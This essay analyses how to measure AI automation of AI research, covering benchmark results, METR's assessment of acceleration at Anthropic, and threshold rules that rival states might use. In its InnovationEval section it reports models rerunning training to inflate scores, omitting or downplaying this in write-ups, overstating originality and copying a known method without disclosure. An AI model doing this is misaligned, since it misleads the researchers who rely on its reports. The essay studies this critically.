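A task share adds up separately scored tasks, but a laboratory gains little from an experiment that is mostly done and never finished. Several groups have therefore given agents whole projects, or long stretches of them, and checked the results. The agents do much worse than expected from their scores on single tasks. Yet progress appears to have sped up considerably at Anthropic, whose agents presumably have similar weaknesses.

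### How good steps add up to failed projects

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early test, contains 461 tasks built from 51 papers presented at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Each agent received a paper's research question, an outline of its method, and its code with the relevant parts removed. The agent had 40 minutes to plan the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores are useful only for showing how successes on individual steps combine.

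| Part of the experiment | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Writing the code | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code runs as expected | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| The four scores multiplied together | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| Experiments with all four correct | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If the parts of a project succeed or fail independently, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the probability that all of them succeed is

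$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If four parts each succeed about a fifth of the time, $P$ is below 0.2%. The measured rates were a little higher than the products, but this is weak evidence that the errors were related, because Kon and colleagues ran o3-mini's code for 420 experiments, and 0.5% of 420 is only two experiments. The multiplication is also rough, because the design and code scores are the average proportion of requirements an agent met. An agent that met a fifth of the design requirements every time would score 20% but never produce a correct design.

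The scores for single parts were also too high. Some agents wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and dummy code sometimes ran without errors. The average score across all agents was 20.6% when a run only had to pass a check for cheating. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the code had to be right too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run.

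In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same projects. Suppose a project has five steps and an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes 33% of projects. If instead half the projects are easy, with a 98% success rate per step, and half are hard, with 62%, the average is still 80% per step, but the agent finishes 50% of projects because most of its failures fall in the hard half. At the extreme, if the same fifth of projects go wrong at every step, it finishes 80%.

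Errors can also be correlated between attempts at the same step, which makes retrying less effective. If the agent notices each failed step and has an independent second try, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step, and it finishes 82% of projects. If the second try fails for the same reason as the first, retrying achieves nothing. An agent that doesn't notice a failure won't retry, and a second copy of the same model may overlook the same mistake when it checks the work. Project completion therefore depends heavily on how often agents recognise their own failures, which scores for individual tasks barely measure.

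### Searching for a method as good as a human one

EXP-Bench gave agents the question and an outline of the method, so it did not test whether they could come up with an idea worth trying. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests this. Its first version requires an agent to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one, and compares the agent's gain with that of a human-designed method from a recent paper the model has never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

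*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to carry out a whole research project, from thinking of ideas to analysing the results. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither found anything comparable to SDPO.

Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

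The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." Both models repeated nearly identical training runs when they made little progress, so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

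Such reruns can make a useless method look good. If its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Someone who reads only the write-up may then put the method into the laboratory's next model, and anyone who knows about this behaviour has to check everything.

InnovationEval does not show that a typical human researcher would have done better. SDPO is a published success, and many people who try to improve post-training with a similar budget probably find nothing worth publishing. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same chips and problem. InnovationEval also covers only one problem, and the two models that tackled it without knowing the answer were already out of date by December 2026. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have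 scored far lower.

Owen and Bye's other results are harder to explain by an unfair comparison. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while they were finishing the work, and the models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when they gave it the text of the paper.

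Those models did not have to come up with the idea, so they must have failed at the coding, the experiments or the interpretation of results. Real labs are therefore likely to divide work less neatly than the example lab, where AI does all the coding and people only interpret results and choose projects. In a real lab, people may keep a small part of almost every task.

### Results from other tests

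Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. *MLS-Bench* contains 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent has to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds under other conditions and at other scales. Agents could not reliably beat methods designed by people, and they were better at tuning settings than at inventing methods. The record of the nanoGPT speedrun suggests that tuning can produce large gains, so agents' weakness at inventing methods may slow research less than it seems to.

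In November 2026, five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges in a benchmark from the company Synthetic Sciences. The agents had 12 hours and access to powerful chips, and they had to develop their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. In July, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

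The best model beat human experts on TasteVal, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because a model could easily pass TasteVal and fail InnovationEval. Jaffe and Sherburn used fixed problems and a separate coding agent, which removed two of the places where a project can fail. The budget was also much smaller, at 40 hours on one chip, and the standard to beat was an expert working under the same conditions rather than a published breakthrough.

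The difference between designing a study and choosing a question also appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models in political economy against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models have also been tested on ordinary office work, which requires far less invention than research. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard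 Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A model can therefore earn about two-thirds of the marks and still produce work that an employer would send back. An assessor who puts 0.65 into a task share treats partly finished work as 65% usable. That is sometimes fair, as when a draft needs a better ending, but an analysis with one wrong assumption at the start may take as long to repair as to redo.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

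METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a very different impression. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

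METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is based on an index of benchmarks. The company's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, a qualification that AP (2026) dropped from its summary. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR leaves open whether this is because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

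METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. If outsiders could examine it, this finding would be the best evidence yet that the tasks left to people are not about to hold research back.

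METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company withheld most of the key evidence from publication to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's conclusion is therefore a judgment by people who saw the data, and others have to decide how far to trust that judgment.

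This conclusion is also narrower than "there are no bottlenecks", because something may already be holding research back without preventing it from accelerating further. A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) suggests this. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted version.

The calculation starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty. But improving algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in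 algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

On this account, AI makes each researcher work as if ten times faster, but the laboratory as a whole improves its models only twice as fast. Computing power has not grown to match the gain in labour, so it is a bottleneck that limits the speedup but does not prevent it.

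Ten times is far above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, which used code output from the second quarter of 2026. Better internal models may explain some of the gap. But under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to have removed at least 90% of the original working time, which fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the work in August. The lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4, would fit better. On Cotra's assumptions, it would require algorithms to improve only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour increase of 2.6 to 3.2 times, close to Kwa's figure, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

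### How research can speed up while whole projects fail

METR's findings are compatible with the failures on whole projects, mainly because a laboratory's staff can fix an agent's mistakes. A test like InnovationEval measures how agents perform without that help.

At the example lab, AI does 18 tasks that used to fill 80 of every 100 hours. Suppose the agents are less reliable than before, and people redo every failed task by hand. People still spend 20 hours on interpretation and direction, and they spend 5 hours on review, which finds all the failures.

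| Agents' success at each task | Projects in which all 18 tasks succeed | Hours people work, out of the original 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 41 | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 15% | 33 | 3.0 times |
| 95% | 40% | 29 | 3.4 times |
| 99% | 83% | 25.8 | 3.9 times |

The second column assumes that errors are independent. Agents that succeed at 80% of the tasks almost never complete all 18 without help, yet the laboratory works more than twice as fast as it did before AI. Raising their success rate from 80% to 99% makes unaided success about 46 times as common but increases the speed-up by only about 60%. Scores on a test of whole projects could therefore rise sharply in a year when the pace of research rose modestly, or barely rise while the pace doubled.

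The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval matter because the table assumes that people can find failures quickly. If reviewing took 20 hours instead of 5, the speed-up in the first row would fall from 2.4 to 1.8. A laboratory could benefit more from agents that report their failures honestly than from slightly more capable agents that hide them.

Owen and Bye also used models that anyone could buy, while Anthropic's researchers work with newer, unreleased ones. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one sudden jump, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models might also do better on whole projects. METR's assessment cannot settle this because, according to Lorica, METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to those models.

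A third explanation is that AI is improving fastest at work with clear answers. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. This is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction. The rate at which Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks could therefore double while the models get only slightly better at choosing what to study.

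This explanation is incomplete, because InnovationEval also has a clear measure of success. The agents knew which scores they had to raise and could test every idea, but they had no known route to the goal, and each test took a lot of resources. "Well-specified" can mean that the goal is clear or that the steps are, and many problems in AI research have a clear goal but no clear steps.

### Why the tests are getting harder to interpret

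Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November on public models. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR originally based its time horizon on tasks that people had also completed. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer to remain hard, and paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

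The updated set therefore includes tasks whose length METR has estimated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An error in the estimate carries over into the result. If METR estimates four weeks for a task that would take a person two, a model that completes it will appear to have a longer time horizon than it has.

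METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. These tasks are closer to setting research direction than coding benchmarks are, but the results depend on what a few staff members find useful. Another organisation might disagree with their judgments, and a program could not settle the disagreement.

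Even a test with an exact score can show two different trends. The three-month doubling time in TasteVal refers to the models' advantage in computing time, which doubled every 14 months before December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. One possible reason is that scores rise slowly as experiments use more computing time, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large saving in time. A government could cite the first measure to show that a rival was accelerating, while the rival cited the second to dispute it.

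The gap between benchmarks and daily work is larger still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. One extrapolates from benchmark scores, and the other comes from company data on how staff use AI. The benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

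Naam concludes that the influential forecasts are wrong, and they may well be wrong about messy work. But OpenAI's internal rates count only tasks that agents completed without intervention, and an agent that fails alone may need just one sentence of advice. The rates are therefore better evidence of how far agents can work alone than of how much they can speed up a laboratory, which they can do long before they can work without help.

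These tests may not stay valid for long. InnovationEval depended on a paper that models had not seen, and within months new models had probably trained on it. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the exercise with other methods, which will require a new discovery each time. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to avoid this problem, but a state threatened with sabotage over the test's result could not then check whether the tasks were fair.

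## Turning a task share into a threshold between states

Even if two governments agreed on a task list, scores and weights, they would still need a rule for deciding from these whether a lab has crossed the threshold, because a threat has to depend on a yes-or-no answer. The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of weights. At the example lab, AI does 18 of the 20 tasks, while people interpret the results and choose the projects. Five plausible rules give conflicting answers about whether this lab has crossed the threshold.

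### Five rules for the same laboratory

The simplest rule sets one cut-off for the weighted share, say 90%. The example lab's share is 90% by count, 80% by hours, 62% by cost and 40% by importance, so it reaches the cut-off only if every task counts equally. Even then, it meets the rule only if the agreement requires "at least 90%" rather than "more than 90%".

An inspector applying this rule needs the full task list, a score for every task and the weights. A rival mostly sees the shares that a company chooses to publish, which can mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*). Two months later, the company still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude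 Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). A government that mistook that 80% for a share of research tasks would have thought Anthropic was close to the threshold.

A single share can also hide which tasks people have kept. The example lab's hour-weighted share would reach 90% if agents took over either the interpretation of results or research direction, but a rival would worry much more about the second.

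A minimum for every group of tasks avoids that problem. The laboratory crosses the line only if

$$\min_g S_g \geq c,$$

where $S_g$ is the task share within group $g$ and $c$ is the cut-off. Governments then don't have to agree on how much coding counts relative to research direction. Four of the example lab's six groups are at 100%. Analysis is at 67% by count, and research direction is at zero, so the lab fails any minimum at all.

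The rule requires the same records as a single share, kept separately for each group of tasks. A rival state can observe some groups more easily than others. Large experiments use a lot of power and many chips, but people can choose a research direction in conversation. The group that determines whether the threshold has been crossed may therefore be the hardest to observe.

A minimum for each group also gives states a reason to dispute the boundaries between groups. Owen's list puts choosing projects together with having ideas. Grouped that way, ideation at the example lab has three tasks, of which AI does two, and no group is below 67%. With a minimum of 50% in each group, the change in grouping alone would put the lab over the threshold. If communication were its own group, a state could also stay below the threshold indefinitely by having people write all the status reports.

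Governments could instead name a few decisive tasks and set the threshold at the point where AI does all of them. For the example lab, these might be interpreting results, choosing questions, continuing or stopping projects, and assigning people and chips, none of which it has automated. This rule needs no weights, and its result doesn't depend on how finely coding is divided.

The evidence would come from records of decisions. Chan and colleagues say two useful sources are among the easiest for a company to start collecting: data on how it uses AI in high-stakes decisions and lists of what its AI systems are permitted to do. A foreign government would need an inspector or an informant to see either.

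The obvious way to evade the rule is to have a manager sign whatever the agents recommend. To prevent this, an agreement could count a decision as automated when people accept the AI's recommendation unchanged at least 95% of the time. But a manager who read every recommendation carefully would also accept 95% of them if they were good. The rule can also err in the opposite direction. A laboratory where AI chose all the projects but people still wrote the code by hand would have automated every task on the list and gained little speed.

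Human hours per unit of research are closer to what a rival fears, because they fall as research speeds up. Under this rule, a laboratory crosses the line when

$$\frac{H_t}{Q_t} \leq (1-c)\,\frac{H_0}{Q_0}.$$

$H$ is the hours people work and $Q$ is the amount of research they produce, measured now ($t$) and before automation ($0$). With $c$ at 90%, a lab crosses the threshold when research that used to take people 100 hours takes them at most 10. The example lab still needs 25 hours, including time spent reviewing AI's work, so it has not crossed the threshold.

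$H$ is the easiest quantity to observe in any of the five rules, because payrolls supply the hours and outsiders can estimate researcher headcount from public sources. $Q$ is harder to measure. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as before, so an amount of code that once took 100 human hours now takes 12.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times implies 40 hours. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. That implies about 8 hours, which would cross the threshold. The three figures refer to slightly different months, but they differ mostly because of what each counts as research. The ratio also falls when a laboratory buys more chips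 and gets more out of each researcher, even if AI has taken over no work.

The last rule replaces lists and hours with a test. An inspector gives the laboratory's AI a set of complete research projects, and the laboratory crosses the line if the AI finishes, say, nine in ten with no human help. The test requires problems the AI hasn't seen, a great many chips and the laboratory's best model. A rival can buy access to public models and test those, but not the unreleased ones, which are more capable. Brinsa notes that even METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, neither requested nor received access to test Anthropic's unreleased models.

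A laboratory could fail such a test on purpose by submitting a weaker model or setting the model up badly. Even an unintentional failure is not very reassuring, because agents that almost never finish a project alone can still more than double the pace of research, as the earlier arithmetic for the example lab showed.

### Triggering too early and too late

Suppose agents in the example lab next take over interpreting results. Later they also choose the projects, and a director spends one hour approving their choices for every 100 hours people originally worked. An assessor who requires full autonomy would still score research direction at 0. The table applies a 90% version of each rule, assuming that people can move to whatever work remains, that the lab needs its tasks in fixed proportions and that it has enough chips.

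| | AI does 18 tasks | AI also interprets results | AI also chooses projects, with human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours, out of the original 100 | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Speed-up | 4 times | 6.7 times | 17 times |
| Share by count | Crossed (90%) | Crossed (95%) | Crossed (95%) |
| Share by hours | Not crossed (80%) | Crossed (90%) | Crossed (90%) |
| Share by cost | Not crossed (62%) | Not crossed (77%) | Not crossed (77%) |
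| Share by importance | Not crossed (40%) | Not crossed (60%) | Not crossed (60%) |
| Minimum in every group | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Named decisive tasks | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| At most 10 human hours | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Whole projects without help | Not crossed | Not crossed | Probably crossed |

A count of tasks would trigger the threat in the first column. Rivals would have grounds to sabotage a laboratory whose staff still choose every project and could change course at their next meeting. The laboratory could also get back below the threshold with almost no effort. If a person launched the training runs, AI would do 17 of 20 tasks, or 85%.

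A threshold that waits for the last human task has the opposite fault, because it can trigger too late. With enough chips, a laboratory that spent six months in the third column would do more than eight years' worth of research at its old pace without crossing the threshold set by either the group minimum or the list of decisive tasks. All four weighted shares also stay the same between the second and third columns, although the speed-up more than doubles. Because the sign-off keeps research direction at 0, the shares would stay the same under any choice of weights, and changing that would require a lower bar for calling a task automated.

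Anthropic's own figures suggest that the late trigger is the more pressing problem. In August 2026, Claude ran none of the company's research autonomously and led about a quarter of it. METR estimates that by October models were improving about twice as fast as before, yet no rule that waits for autonomy would have triggered. Months earlier, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

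Whether the count in the first column is a false alarm depends on what the rival fears. Hendrycks and Khoja feared both a lead that nobody could close and a loss of human control. A fourfold speed-up risks creating such a lead whether or not people steer the research, but the risk of losing control depends heavily on who chooses the projects. A rule based on human hours suits a rival worried about the lead, and a list of decisive tasks suits one worried about control, so a single number can't serve both purposes well.

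Two thresholds might work better than one. Crossing the first could oblige a state to admit inspectors, and only crossing the second would carry the threat of sabotage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly allows that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards. A false alarm at the first threshold would lead to an unwelcome inspection rather than sabotage. However, a state that expected inspection to lead to sabotage would have reason to hide its progress from the start.

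### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies already include thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. The three leading American developers all combine a test of whether AI can replace human researchers with a test of how fast research progresses. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

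| Company | Replacement test | Pace test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, "critical" level of self-improvement | An AI research scientist better than any human | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months |
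| Google DeepMind | AI could fully automate the work of any team at Google that is improving AI, at comparable cost | AI progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

OpenAI also has a lower level, called "high", at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

None of these thresholds uses a task share. The closest was an older Anthropic threshold. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* records that in October 2024 one way to reach it was for AI to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Anthropic has since dropped the representative tasks. The remaining tests, of whether AI could replace researchers, resemble a task share of 100%. They have the same difficulty with token supervisors, although "could stand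 in for" refers to ability, so keeping a supervisor who adds nothing would not keep AI below the threshold.

The pace tests measure the rate of progress rather than the inputs to it. Anthropic illustrates what doubling that rate means with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the rate of progress is therefore a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier wording of the threshold could be read as either, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April after readers pointed out that it could be clearer.

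A pace test fits the rival's fear of falling behind better than any task share, but someone has to judge how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because progress can also speed up when a company hires people or buys chips. The test also needs a baseline. Anthropic uses both the fastest extended progress it saw without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and the rate it would otherwise expect. Only the company has the data for either.

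By October 2026, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both of the company's levels as not reached, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch, which put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%. It gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern met that company's stated goal, largely because people disagree about whether the system counts as "autonomous", even though only credit is at stake in this public milestone.

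### One threshold, several readings

Anthropic's threshold has since been tested in practice. The company's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold".

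The disagreement was over a very small difference. According to the public version, AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

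*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares the company's successive statements, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Several more readings appeared within a week of METR's review.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
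| 5 November | METR, on the models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 6 November | Cotra, on METR's wider assessment | Apparently crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

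The readings don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different dates and models. Anthropic's last two statements differ because the threshold covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner sees the point of including expectations, because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than an observation. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

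This was close to a best case for deterrence, because the reviewers had months of access, shared the company's concern about safety and agreed with it about the level of risk. They still could not say firmly whether the true value behind the estimate of 1.97 was above or below 2. The benchmark evidence in METR's later assessment fits anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. A rival government would have started from the public wording and public models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9.

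The stakes of meeting the threshold were also low. Anthropic has said it is evaluating the implications. Its policy's plans for this stage include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats, but the company says it cannot commit alone to its more ambitious industry-wide recommendations. If crossing the threshold had triggered an attack on a data centre, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for observed results, and a rival would have had a strong reason to act on expectations.

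A threshold of 90% of tasks would clearly not have been met in August, with the share at 26%. But task share doesn't measure acceleration, which was what everyone was arguing about.

### Who sets the weights and who may change them

No government appears to have proposed a threshold based on a task share. Chan and colleagues suggest data they think governments could collect confidentially, but it would not directly support such a threshold. They suggest reports on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts oversight, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. They do expect policymakers to consider whether to require a minimum level of human involvement, which would be similar to the rules based on decisive tasks and human hours.

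If states adopted a task share, a company could hardly set its own weights. Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. It adds that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Outside reviewers also catch plain mistakes. When METR examined the February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

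A joint commission of the rival states is the natural candidate to set the weights. One advantage is that the same weights would apply to both sides, so a government that pushed for equal weights to make a rival's laboratory look automated would make its own look automated too. This restraint weakens when one side is ahead. If the trailing state's AI did only the seven coding tasks on the example lab's list, its laboratory would score 35% by count, and that state could demand equal weights at no risk to itself.

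States would therefore find it easier to agree on weights before anyone is near the threshold. There may not be much time. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Extrapolating that far from a few months of subjective ratings is risky, but a commission that took three years to agree might well be too late.

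Any weights would then need revising as the work changed. Companies often revise their own policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a laboratory that technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find some way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. A state that rewrote a shared red line just after crossing it would destroy the agreement, so both sides would have to consent to any change.

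Even with consent, there is no neutral way to convert an old threshold into a new one. Suppose the threshold is 90% by hours and the commission wants to weight tasks by importance instead. The example lab could have reached the old threshold by automating interpretation, which gives 60% by importance, or by automating research direction, which gives 80%. Both figures are faithful translations of the old threshold, so the commission would have to decide again which laboratories it meant to forbid.

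It would also need a default for when its members could not agree. If the old weights stayed in force, a state that benefited from them could block every revision. If the threshold lapsed instead, a state about to cross it could escape it by refusing to agree. Keeping the old weights is probably the better default, since it leaves a threshold in place, and a fixed review date would limit how outdated the weights became.

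### Publishing several shares at once

The commission might avoid part of the dispute by publishing the share under several weightings. For the example lab, it would report all four figures, from 40% by importance to 90% by count. Because the share is a weighted sum, any compromise between the four sets of weights gives a figure in that range. Averaging the four sets, for instance, gives 68%.

Governments can judge from the width of the range whether their disagreement about weights matters yet. When AI did only the coding tasks, the shares were 35% by count, 40% by hours and 31% by cost, and the importance share could not have been above 40%. The laboratory was therefore far below a 90% threshold whichever weights were used. The range widens as AI finishes the tasks that everyone can specify, and narrows again only when AI takes over the tasks whose weight is disputed.

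A range of shares still needs a rule for when the threat applies. If any one share reaching 90% is enough, the example lab has crossed the line because of its equally weighted share alone. If all of them must reach 90%, the threat comes late because it doesn't apply until the importance share gets there. The two conditions could serve as the two lines suggested earlier, with inspection when the first share reaches 90% and the threat of sabotage when the last one does.

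The objection to a range is that each government could quote the figure that suits it. A rival would cite the 90% and the laboratory's own government the 40%. But each can already do this more easily by choosing a method and publishing only its result. If both sides had all four figures and the task scores, they could see that the whole gap comes from two tasks, and inspectors could concentrate on how the laboratory interprets results and chooses projects.

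Companies would resist publishing scores for every task. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might rely on industry-wide aggregates instead. These work for following a trend but would not work for a red line, because one laboratory could cross it while the average stayed well below. If four laboratories in a country stood at 50% and a fifth had reached 100%, the average would be 60%.
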